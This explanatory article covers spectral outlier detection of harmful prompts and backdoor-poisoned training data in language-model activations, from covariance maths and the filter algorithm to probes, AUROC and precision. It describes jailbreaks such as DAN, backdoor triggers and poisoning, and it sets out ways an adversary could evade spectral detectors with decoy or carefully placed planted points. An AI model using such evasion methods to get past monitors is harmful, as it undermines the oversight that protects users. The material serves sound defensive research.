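# Spectral outlier methods for detecting harmful inputs in model activations

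## Activations, covariance and the two detection problems

Spectral outlier methods use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a data set's covariance matrix to find an unusual group of points. They come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupt. Tran, Li and Mądry brought them to neural networks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), using them to find training examples that an attacker had planted. Researchers now apply them to the internal states of large language models, hoping to separate harmful prompts from benign ones without collecting labelled examples of harm.

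The word "spectral" has a second use in this field. *Spectral Guardrails*, for instance, detects prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) using the connectivity of the model's attention graph rather than the covariance of its activations.

### From a prompt to a point

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector of numbers for it, called the activation. In most current models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and this running total is called the residual stream. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) examines two small model families, one with activations of 896 numbers and the other with 1,024. Activations in larger models have several thousand.

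Detectors that use one vector per prompt usually take it from the last token. In these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. Other detectors take an average or a maximum over all tokens, or score every token separately. Detection can also depend heavily on how the prompt is formatted. In a second paper, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) read the last token of the same prompts with and without the model's chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's turn. On average across four small models, a simple detector caught 91% of harmful prompts with the template and 69% without it, with false alarms on 1% of benign prompts in both cases.

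A thousand prompts become a thousand points in a space of perhaps a thousand dimensions, and a spectral method operates only on those points.

### Mean, covariance and eigenvectors

As a simple example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and ten prompts give ten points. Eight are benign and lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Two are harmful and lie at (4, 6) and (6, 4).

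The mean of the cloud is the average point μ, here (1, 1). Subtracting it from every point centres the cloud. The covariance matrix then records how the centred points spread:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the two coordinates, both 5.4 in this example. The off-diagonal entry, 3.8, is the average product of the centred coordinates. It is positive because points with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second coordinate.

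The matrix also gives the variance in any slanted direction. For a unit vector u, the variance of the points' projections onto u is uᵀCu. An eigenvector is a direction v that the matrix scales without turning, so that Cv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The top eigenvector, or first principal component, is the direction of greatest variance. In the example it is (0.71, 0.71), the diagonal on which the harmful pair is centred, with variance 9.2. The other eigenvector, (0.71, −0.71), has variance 1.6. Without the two harmful prompts, the variance is 1.5 in every direction, so no eigenvector stands out.

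The simplest spectral score is the squared projection of each centred point onto the top eigenvector. Both harmful prompts score 32 and the highest benign score is 8, so any threshold between 8 and 32 separates the two groups. Computing this score doesn't require labels showing which prompts are harmful.

Papers often use singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. If the centred points are the rows of a matrix M, the right singular vectors of M are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is the square of the matching singular value divided by the number of points. In the example, the singular values are about 9.6 and 4.

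The example makes the method look better than it would on real prompts, because its benign points form a round cloud. Real prompts differ in language, topic, length and format, and any of these can produce more variance than harm does. The top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance whatever the cause, so it may reflect one of these differences instead of harm.

### Harmful inputs and planted ones

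A harmful input is a prompt that asks for, or is built to produce, output the model should not give, such as a program that steals passwords. Neither the wording nor the topic is enough to identify one. A question about how to kill a Python process contains an alarming verb but is harmless. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats network scanning as harmful only when its purpose is offensive, but treats credential theft as always harmful. Which prompts count as harmful therefore depends on the policy in use, and so does a detector's measured accuracy.

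A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to play a character free of its usual rules. People copy these prompts from one another. In the chat logs used in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), 6,403 messages matched a list of jailbreak phrases, but only 2,199 were distinct, and a single DAN template accounted for 191 of the matches.

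A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later switches on with a trigger in the input. Training examples inserted to plant a backdoor are called poisoned examples. In one case, Tran and colleagues used pictures of planes with one pixel changed to grey and the label "bird". The trained network recognised ordinary planes as well as before, but it usually classified planes with the grey pixel as birds.

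Language models are vulnerable to the same attack, and the planted share of the training data can be tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents did similar damage to models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. So as the training set grows, the contamination rate ε, the share of the data that comes from the planted group, falls without making the attack less harmful.

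### Searching a mixed set, or comparing with a benign reference

Detecting harmful inputs without labelled harmful examples can mean either of two problems. In the mixed-set problem, the defender has unlabelled data, suspects that a minority of it is harmful or planted, and wants to find that minority. In the benign-reference problem, the defender has data known to be benign and wants to decide whether each new input belongs with it. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the documentation of the scikit-learn software library, calls the first problem outlier detection and the second novelty detection.

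With a mixed set, the defender needs no labels or clean data, and at most a rough upper bound on ε. But the method assumes that the hidden group is a minority, that its average activation differs from the clean average by a gap (Δ) that is large relative to the spread of the points, and that no harmless division in the data produces a larger spread than the hidden group does. The method also needs a whole batch, since a single prompt has no covariance. It is therefore better suited to cleaning a training set or reviewing last week's traffic than to judging a single prompt before answering it.

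A spectral score detects harmful prompts more easily when their activations are shifted the same way, because the shifts add up along one direction. For example, 191 copies of one jailbreak template form a very dense cluster, which helps a spectral score find them. Harmful prompts that each differed from the benign ones in a different direction would be much harder to find this way. Spectral methods therefore differ from much of the standard toolkit, such as the outlier detectors in scikit-learn, which assume that outliers sit in sparse regions and cannot form a dense cluster.

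The benign-reference problem suits live use. In the two-dimensional example, the eight benign points have their mean at (0, 0) and a standard deviation of about 1.2 in every direction. A new prompt at (4, 6) lies 5.9 standard deviations from the mean, while none of the eight lies further than 1.6, so the detector can flag it as soon as it arrives, without needing other harmful prompts for comparison. But a harmless prompt at (−4, −6), written in a language missing from the reference set, lies equally far out and is also flagged. Because the approach treats unfamiliar prompts as suspect, its quality depends on how well the reference set covers what honest users will send.

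A detector fitted without harmful examples depends on its reference data being clean, and on some choices that are hard to make without such examples. Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* to 200 safe prompts, but chose the layer to read by checking which one best separated the harmful test prompts. The procedure as a whole therefore used harmful data, though the gain from this choice was small, as the best and worst layers differed by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

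### The supervised alternative

A simpler alternative to both approaches is a supervised probe, a linear classifier trained on activations labeled harmful or benign. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, w·x + b, and converts it into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. If the probability for a new prompt exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) stress in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Google has put probes for cyber misuse into its Gemini models. Many deployed probes are small neural networks rather than strictly linear classifiers, but they still need labels.

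It is not clear how many labels a detector needs. Llorente-Saguer needed 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts to train a strong linear probe on small models. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses only one to ten positive examples with a large number of negatives, but on spam and honesty tasks rather than harmful prompts. Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, and accuracy was still rising.

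Covariance is useful even when a hundred labels are enough to train a probe, mainly because the defender may not know what to label. Nobody has examples of a backdoor whose trigger is still secret, or of a kind of misuse that no one has yet noticed. Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Where labels do exist, detection is easier with a probe. One simple probe uses the average harmful activation minus the average benign one as its direction. In the two-dimensional example this gives (5, 5), which lies on the same diagonal as the top eigenvector, but the labels guarantee that the direction is related to harm, while the spectral method only assumes it.

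### AUROC and the arithmetic of rare harm

All these detectors produce a score and need a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the two rates against each other across all thresholds. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

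Teams usually fix the false-positive rate first. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that at most 5% of benign validation sessions raised an alarm, and the probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data. The false-positive rate depends on the benign data as well as the detector. With the same thresholds, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign sessions in the main test set and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

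AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would accept, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier that reads text rather than activations, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% at the same false-positive rate.

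Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is harmful, so that 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful and 99,900 benign ones. The probe catches about 80 of the harmful prompts and flags 1% of the benign ones, which is 999. Of the roughly 1,079 alarms, 7.4% are real. Catching every harmful prompt at the same false-positive rate would raise this share only to 9.1%, because nearly all the alarms come from benign prompts. For half of the alarms to be real, the probe would have to keep its catch rate while cutting its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

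The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

precision = ε·TPR / (ε·TPR + (1 − ε)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Neither rate involves ε, since each is a share within one class, and so the ROC curve looks the same whether harm is common or rare. Precision does not:

| Share of harmful prompts (ε) | Precision of the linear probe | Precision of ShieldGemma |
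|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87% | 73% |
| 1% | 45% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 3.0% |

*Both detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%.*

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied the same problem for detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. At an attack rate of 0.1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 0.004, meaning that about one alarm in 250 would be real. They also found that the kind of benign data matters as much as the attack rate. With 2% of sessions attacked, precision was 0.117 against ordinary benign sessions and 0.039 against benign sessions chosen to look suspicious.

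The row of the table that applies to real traffic depends on what counts as harm. *ShareChat* (2025) puts the share of conversations with toxic user content at 6.8% to 9.7%, depending on the detection method, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes 8% when it reports precision. But toxicity in this sense includes rudeness. Requests for serious help with weapons or intrusion are surely much rarer, so the bottom row is a better guide for them.

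Low precision can be acceptable when an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a first stage that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier that used more. A later version, with a linear probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

Rare harmful prompts are hard for a mixed-set detector to find, even before anyone sets a threshold, because they barely change the variance. The harmful pair in the two-dimensional example made up a fifth of the data and raised the variance along its diagonal from 1.5 to 9.2. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same gap between harmful and harmless prompts would raise the variance to 1.55. In a set of a thousand prompts, chance alone produces differences of that size.

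## Why a hidden group shows up in the top eigenvector

The variance that a hidden group adds to a data set depends on its share of the points and on its distance from the rest. Researchers in robust statistics have worked out this relation in detail, usually to estimate the mean of a population when a fraction ε of the sample is corrupt. Corrupt points matter for that problem only when they distort the mean, so a method can estimate the mean accurately and still miss the points that someone screening prompts wants to find.

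### Two models of contamination

Peter Huber, one of the founders of the field, introduced the simpler model in the 1960s. Each point comes from a clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution W with probability ε. The data as a whole then follow the mixture

F = (1 − ε)D + εW

An adversary can choose W freely but cannot see the sample or remove points from it. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) assumes a stronger adversary, who inspects all n clean points, deletes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. Deletion alone can shift the mean without leaving an outlier to find. For example, removing the largest 5% of a bell-shaped sample with standard deviation 1 lowers its mean by about 0.11.

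Harmful prompts in ordinary traffic fit Huber's model fairly well, because people who write jailbreaks don't see or delete other users' prompts. A data poisoner is harder to classify. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture, but the attacks they study mostly add examples. Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that it is still a research question how much such differences in power matter.

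Under either model, collecting more data does not reduce the error to zero. Even for Gaussian data, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the sample can force an error of order ε on any estimator.

### Outliers that look normal one at a time

In one dimension, an adversary can move the average arbitrarily far with a single point, but corrupting a share ε of a Gaussian sample moves the median only by an amount of order ε. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error of order ε in every coordinate, which can add up to ε√d overall. The Tukey median, a point that is central in every direction, avoids the factor √d, but computing it is NP-hard.

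Deleting the outliers first, the obvious alternative, fails because clean points in high dimensions already lie far from their own mean. In a round Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, points lie about 64 units from the centre (the square root of 4,096), and nearly all are within 2 units of that distance. If 5% of the points shift by 11 units in one shared direction, their typical distance from the centre rises only to 64.9. A distance cutoff that flags 1% of the clean points would catch about 17% of the shifted ones. Along the direction of the shift, however, the two groups are 11 standard deviations apart and hardly overlap.

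An adversary can do more damage by placing the planted points at exactly the usual distance of 64, all in the same direction. If they make up 5% of the data, or 250 points in a sample of 5,000, they move the mean by 3.2 units, and no test of distance will pick them out. If the same points lay in random directions, their offsets would largely cancel and move the mean by only about 0.2. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that it may be impossible to tell such scattered points from clean ones, but that estimating the mean doesn't require telling them apart. It only requires detecting a "conspiracy" of outliers, their term for many points that err in roughly the same direction.

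### A shifted mean leaves extra variance

A conspiracy of this kind always leaves a trace in the covariance matrix. Suppose that the planted points, a share ε of the data, move the mean by an amount δ in some direction. Since they are only a small part of the data, they must lie much further out themselves, on average δ/ε from the clean mean in that direction. Their contribution to the variance there is at least about

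ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

When a fraction ε = 0.05 of the points are planted, shifting the mean by 0.5 adds 5 units of variance, while shifting it by 0.1 adds only 0.2. The added variance exceeds 1 when the shift δ exceeds √ε, about 0.22 here. If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, planted points that shift the mean by much more than √ε must create an eigenvalue well above any the clean data could produce. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, call this the crucial observation behind the modern algorithms.

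The converse lets an analyst bound the error in the mean without knowing which points are corrupt. If the largest eigenvalue of the contaminated data's covariance matrix is 1 + λ, the mean is off by at most a constant times √(ελ), plus a term for the error an adversary can cause by deleting clean points. An analyst can compute the top eigenvalue quickly, whereas checking every direction would take time exponential in d.

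The error the certificate allows depends on what is known about the clean data. If their variance is exactly 1 in every direction and their tails are thin, even a small excess is suspicious, and the possible error is only about ε√log(1/ε). If their variance is only known to be at most 1, some direction might have almost no clean variance. Planted points could then add a full unit of variance there without making the total look unusual, which corresponds to a shift of √ε.

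No method can improve on the √ε error bound under the weaker assumption. A clean distribution can have 5% of its points in a cluster 4.5 standard deviations from the rest and still have a variance of at most 1. An adversary could plant an identical cluster in data that had none, and the two data sets would look the same even though their true means differ by 0.22. Likewise, a small cluster of prompts could be part of the clean distribution or a contamination of it.

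### The filter algorithm

Before 2016, every known method for estimating a mean under contamination either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew as a power of it. Two groups then found a way out independently. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. The simpler of their two approaches is the filter. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

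1. Delete any point so far from the others that no clean point could plausibly be there.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto v and find a distance from the mean beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would put there.
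5. Delete all the points beyond that distance and go back to step 2.

In step 4, the algorithm looks for a number T such that the share of points further than T + s from the mean exceeds 8·exp(−T²/2) plus a small correction. The first term is a loose upper bound on the Gaussian tail. The algorithm includes the slack s = 3√(ελ), where λ is the size of the difference found in step 2, because the planted points have shifted the mean from which it measures. When the variance is too large, a suitable T must exist, because planted points with tails as thin as the clean data's could not have produced the excess variance.

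In the earlier case, 5% of the points are shifted by 11 units, and we assume enough data to ignore sampling noise. The variance along the shift is about 6.7, so λ is 5.7 and s is 1.6. At T = 4, the bound allows about 0.5% of the points to lie more than 5.6 units from the mean, but 5% of them do. The algorithm deletes every point beyond that distance, which in a sample of 5,000 would almost certainly remove all 250 planted points and no clean ones. The variance then drops back to 1, and the algorithm stops.

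Real contamination may take more rounds to remove. The proof guarantees that each round removes more planted points than clean ones, and that there are at most d rounds, up to logarithmic factors. An adversary can force many rounds by planting points in many perpendicular directions. Dong and colleagues designed their quantum entropy score, which weighs many directions at once, partly to avoid needing so many rounds.

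*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) took a different route because the top eigenvector can point the wrong way. In its counterexample, the adversary uses a few of the planted points as decoys. For example, 25 of the 250 planted points might sit 64 units out along one axis, half on each side, while the other 225 sit together 11 units out along a second axis. The decoys cancel out in the mean but raise the variance along their axis to about 21, while the main group raises the variance along the second axis to only about 6. The top eigenvector then points along the decoys' axis, and the 225 points that shift the mean have unremarkable scores.

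The algorithm of Lai and colleagues therefore keeps many directions instead of one. After trimming extreme points, it splits the space into the half with the larger eigenvalues and the half with the smaller ones. It uses the ordinary mean in the second half, because outliers that shifted the mean far there would have produced large eigenvalues. It repeats the procedure on the first half until one dimension remains, then takes the median. Starting from 4,096 dimensions, this takes 12 halvings. For spherical Gaussian data the error is of order ε√log d, which grows slowly with the dimension d.

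The filter instead deletes the decoys in its first round and finds the main group in its second. A detector that computes the top eigenvector only once can miss the main group, because it doesn't remove the decoys first.

### When one threshold finds the whole group

A spectral score computed once, as in the two-dimensional example with ten prompts, needs a stronger condition than the filter does. Tran and colleagues call it spectral separability. Let v be the top eigenvector of the covariance of the mixture F, and μ_F the mixture's mean. The groups D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies both

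P(|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t) < ε for X drawn from D, and

P(|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t) < ε for X drawn from W

The spectral score of a point X is ⟨X − μ_F, v⟩². Under this condition, some threshold on the score flags fewer than a fraction ε of the clean points and misses fewer than a fraction ε of the planted ones.

The lemma that Tran and colleagues prove gives a sufficient gap. Write ‖Δ‖ for the length of the gap Δ between the groups' means. If each group has variance at most σ² in every direction, and

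‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the covariance of a mixture. Measured from μ_F, the clean group's mean is at −εΔ and the planted group's mean is at (1 − ε)Δ. Adding the spread within each group to the spread between the two means gives

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

where Σ_D, Σ_W and Σ_F are the covariance matrices of the clean group, the planted group and the mixture. The ten-prompt example confirms the formula. There ε was 0.2 and Δ was (5, 5), so the last term adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 along the diagonal. The clean points add 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the two harmful points, which don't differ from each other in that direction, add nothing. The total is 9.2, the top eigenvalue found earlier.

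The next step is to show that v points roughly along Δ. The variance along Δ itself is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and the top eigenvalue cannot be smaller than that. But the variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩², because the first two terms of the formula contribute at most σ² in any direction. Putting the two bounds together gives

⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

When ‖Δ‖² is 6σ²/ε and ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 82% of ‖Δ‖², so v is at most 25 degrees away from Δ. Let a = |⟨v, Δ⟩| be the gap along v, which is then at least 2.22σ/√ε.

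It remains to place the threshold. Along v, the clean group is centred εa from the mixture's mean, and the planted group (1 − ε)a from it on the other side. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with variance at most σ²: no more than a share 1/k² of its points lie further than kσ from its mean. To keep each error below ε, the threshold must therefore be more than σ/√ε from both centres. There is room for it if

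(1 − 2ε)a > 2σ/√ε

At ε = 0.05, the left-hand side is about 2.002 in units of σ/√ε, just above the required 2. The margin is larger for smaller ε, so the lemma follows.

Tran and colleagues state the lemma for every ε below one half, but its constant of 6 is too small when ε is large. Suppose ε is 0.4, σ is 1 and the data vary in only one dimension. The lemma's gap is then 3.87, with the clean group centred at −1.55 and the planted group at 2.32. Each group can have 40% of its points 1.22 below its own mean without exceeding variance 1. This puts those clean points at −2.77 and those planted points at 1.10. The clean points are farther from zero, so they have higher scores, and every threshold misplaces at least 40% of one group. The problem hardly matters when harmful inputs are rare, with ε well below 0.05.

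### What the lemma requires in numbers

With σ = 1, the required gap is √(6/ε), which is about 11 when 5% of the data are planted and about 35 when 0.5% are. A hidden group ten times rarer must lie about three times further away.

At ε = 0.05 and a gap of about 11, with variance 1 in every direction within both groups, the top eigenvalue is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 6.7. Along the top eigenvector, the clean points are centred at −0.55 and the planted ones at 10.4. The clean points have an average score of 1.3, and 19 in 20 of them score below 5. The planted points average 109 and most score between 70 and 155, so a threshold of 30 separates the two groups.

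If both groups are Gaussian, that threshold misplaces fewer than one point in a million, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only a rate of no more than about 4%. The bound is loose because it must also hold for distributions with a few per cent of their points as far from the mean as the variance allows. Gaussian groups would meet the definition of spectral separability at ε = 0.05 with a gap just under 4. At ε = 0.005, a gap of 5.4 would be enough, instead of 35.

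A gap of 35 is so large that the lemma adds little in a round cloud of 4,096 dimensions. The planted points would lie about 73 units from the centre, while clean points lie about 64 units away and rarely differ from that by more than 2. Distance alone would therefore be enough to identify the planted points.

Activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the condition harder to meet. The σ in the lemma is the spread in the widest direction, even if harm shows up in a narrow one. Suppose that differences in language give prompts a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, and that the standard deviation in every other direction is 1. The lemma then requires a gap of 110 at ε = 0.05. That requirement is again conservative, but the method would still miss a harmful group shifted by 11 units in a narrow direction, because the top eigenvector would point along the language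 direction until the shift reached about 46 units. Whitening, which rescales the data so that clean points have equal variance in every direction, removes the problem, but it requires a good estimate of the clean covariance.

The lemma also depends on its assumption about the planted group's own spread. The decoys of Lai and colleagues violate this assumption by giving the group a very large variance along one axis. Harmful prompts of several unrelated kinds could do the same without anyone intending it.

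### Sampling noise and the random-matrix threshold

So far v has been the top eigenvector of the true mixture's covariance. A detector has only a sample, and when the number of points is not much larger than the number of dimensions, the sample covariance has large eigenvalues by chance alone. For example, if 5,000 points are drawn from a distribution in 4,096 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the largest sample eigenvalue is about 3.6. The general formula for n such points in d dimensions is (1 + √(d/n))².

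In 2005 the mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found a sharp threshold for when one unusual direction stands out from this noise. They proved it for the largest eigenvalue of a particular kind of random matrix, and later work extended it to other kinds and to eigenvectors. For a hidden group in a round cloud with variance σ², the condition is

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(d/n)

The left-hand side is the variance the group adds. Below the threshold, in the limit of large d and n, the top sample eigenvalue is the same as if the group were absent, and the top eigenvector is no closer to Δ than a random direction. Above the threshold, the eigenvector gradually turns towards Δ as the added variance grows.

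With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 points, √(d/n) is 0.905, so at ε = 0.05 the gap must exceed 4.4 before the top eigenvector carries any information about Δ. The eigenvector is about 60 degrees from Δ at a gap of 5 and about 23 degrees at a gap of 11. A gap of 4 would be enough to separate two Gaussian groups if the right direction were already known, but it can't be found from the top eigenvector of this sample.

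| Share planted (ε) | Gap sufficient by the lemma | Gap sufficient for Gaussian groups, direction known | Gap below which the top eigenvector is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 24 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.5% | 35 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 6.4 | 30 |

*Gaps in units of σ. The last column assumes a round cloud, 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 points.*

For rare groups, finding the direction that separates them is much harder than separating them once it is known. Labels help most here because they supply the direction. More unlabelled data also help, but slowly. At ε = 0.005 and a gap of 5.5, the sample would need more than 180,000 prompts before the top eigenvector began to point towards the harmful ones. These figures are only a rough guide because they describe an idealised cloud, whereas in real activations a few directions hold much of the variance, which changes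 the threshold.

The formal guarantees require far more data than the threshold does. Tran and colleagues prove a finite-sample version of their lemma for groups whose points are not spread too far from their means. It requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε and a sample of order d log n/ε. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the gap must be about 14σ and the sample roughly a million points, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. The 2016 filter needs a sample of order d/ε², which is 1.6 million points before logarithmic factors. These theorems therefore do not cover a spectral detector run on a few thousand prompts, though it may well work.

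### A protected mean can leave the group in place

The guarantee for the mean holds against an adversary who sees the data, does not weaken as the dimension grows, and assumes nothing about the planted points except that they are a small enough minority. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) tested the filter on synthetic data with ε = 0.1 and up to 400 dimensions. The filter's estimate was almost as accurate as the mean of the clean points alone, while the error of simple pruning and of the geometric median grew with the dimension.

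The same work contains a version of the filter for clean data whose variance is only known to be at most σ². With σ = 1, this version stops as soon as the top eigenvalue is 9 or less. In the example with 5% of the points planted at a gap of 11, the top eigenvalue is 6.7, so the algorithm would stop at once and delete nothing, even though one threshold along the top eigenvector would have removed the planted points. Its estimate of the mean would be off by 0.55, which is within its guaranteed error of a constant times √ε.

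A stricter filter can also remove legitimate data. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers, and they tuned the cutoff to delete roughly a fraction ε of the points. When they then added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, the filter removed most of the noise but also some of the real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and the researchers considered it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers. That view is sensible for estimating an average accurately, but not for finding harmful prompts.

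An estimator can also meet the theory's bounds on the error of the mean while ignoring any outlier that barely moves the mean. A request for help with a weapon is just as dangerous if no other harmful prompt shares its activation's direction, but the bounds don't require an algorithm to find it. The lemma on spectral separability guarantees finding nearly all of a hidden group if the group is compact and far from the clean data relative to that data's widest spread. Whether harmful prompts meet those conditions depends on how a model represents them, and the theorems assume nothing about that.

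## Scores that use more than one direction

In a two-axis version of the earlier language example, benign prompts have variance 100 along the first axis, which reflects language, and variance 1 along the second. Harmful prompts make up 5% of the data and differ only by a shift of 11 units along the second axis, which raises the overall variance there to about 6.7. The top eigenvector is therefore the language axis. Both groups have the same distribution along that axis, so scoring prompts by it gives an AUROC of 0.5.

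*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in image classifiers, where poisoned and clean pictures commonly differed along directions of low variance. The two remedies, which work best together, are to rescale the data so that the clean points form a round cloud and to score each point along many directions at once.

### Extreme values in language-model activations

Language-model activations can be far more lopsided than the example. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent models from eight families on 5,000 texts. Under the existing definition they used, a number in an activation vector is a "massive activation" if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the vector's median absolute value. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. In Qwen2.5-7B, one number reached 13,248 in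 a vector whose median was 5. In Gemma-3-27B, one reached 696,320 against a median of 31. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, which most detectors read. Parameter count is a poor guide to these peaks, since the Qwen3.5 models stayed below about 1,000 at every size tested.

The extreme values occur in a few fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B, *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found them only in certain dimensions, and mainly at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appeared in the early layers, persisted through the middle ones and faded in the last few. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a small number of early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. They then persist because later layers only add to the residual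 stream.

A large value doesn't necessarily produce a large variance. If every prompt ends with the same template token, and that token always has the same extreme value, subtracting the mean removes it. A detector that reads only this token may therefore avoid a large variance, but one that scores every token or compares prompts with different endings may not. For example, if one vector in a hundred has the value 8,000 in some dimension and the others have values near zero, the variance in that dimension is more than 600,000.

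*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured the variance of activations for English words in context. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single principal component held at least 90% of the variance. Reaching 90% took 2,051 of the 4,096 components in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,279 components in OLMo-2-7B. The largest activation values were about 8,000 in the Qwen model but 30 to 40 in the Llama and OLMo models. In the first three models, a top-eigenvector score computed on such data would measure little except one outlier direction. The variance was spread much more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B, but 240 components still held half of it, compared with 2,048 if the spread were perfectly even.

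Reading the last layer doesn't solve the problem either. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that many models have outlier dimensions there, most of which are not outliers in earlier layers. These dimensions help the model predict frequent words, so variance along them probably has more to do with the likely next word than with harm. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens.

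### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

A defender who knows the clean mean μ_D and the clean covariance Σ_D can remove these differences in scale. Whitening replaces each point x with

x̃ = Σ_D^(−1/2) (x − μ_D)

The matrix Σ_D^(−1/2) divides the point's component along each eigenvector by the clean standard deviation in that direction. In the example, it divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, so benign prompts have variance 1 along both axes. The harmful group is still 11 units away along the second axis. The average squared distance from the clean mean is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 121) = 7.05 along the second axis and 1 along the first. The top eigenvector of the whitened data therefore points towards the harmful prompts.

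The length of the whitened vector is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ_D)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (x − μ_D))

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum, over all eigenvectors, of the squared projection divided by the clean variance along that eigenvector. In the example, a benign prompt at (20, 0) is 2 units from the clean mean by this measure, and a harmful one at (0, 11) is 11 units away, although the benign prompt is further away in ordinary distance. The calculation needs only clean statistics and one new point, so it suits the benign-reference problem.

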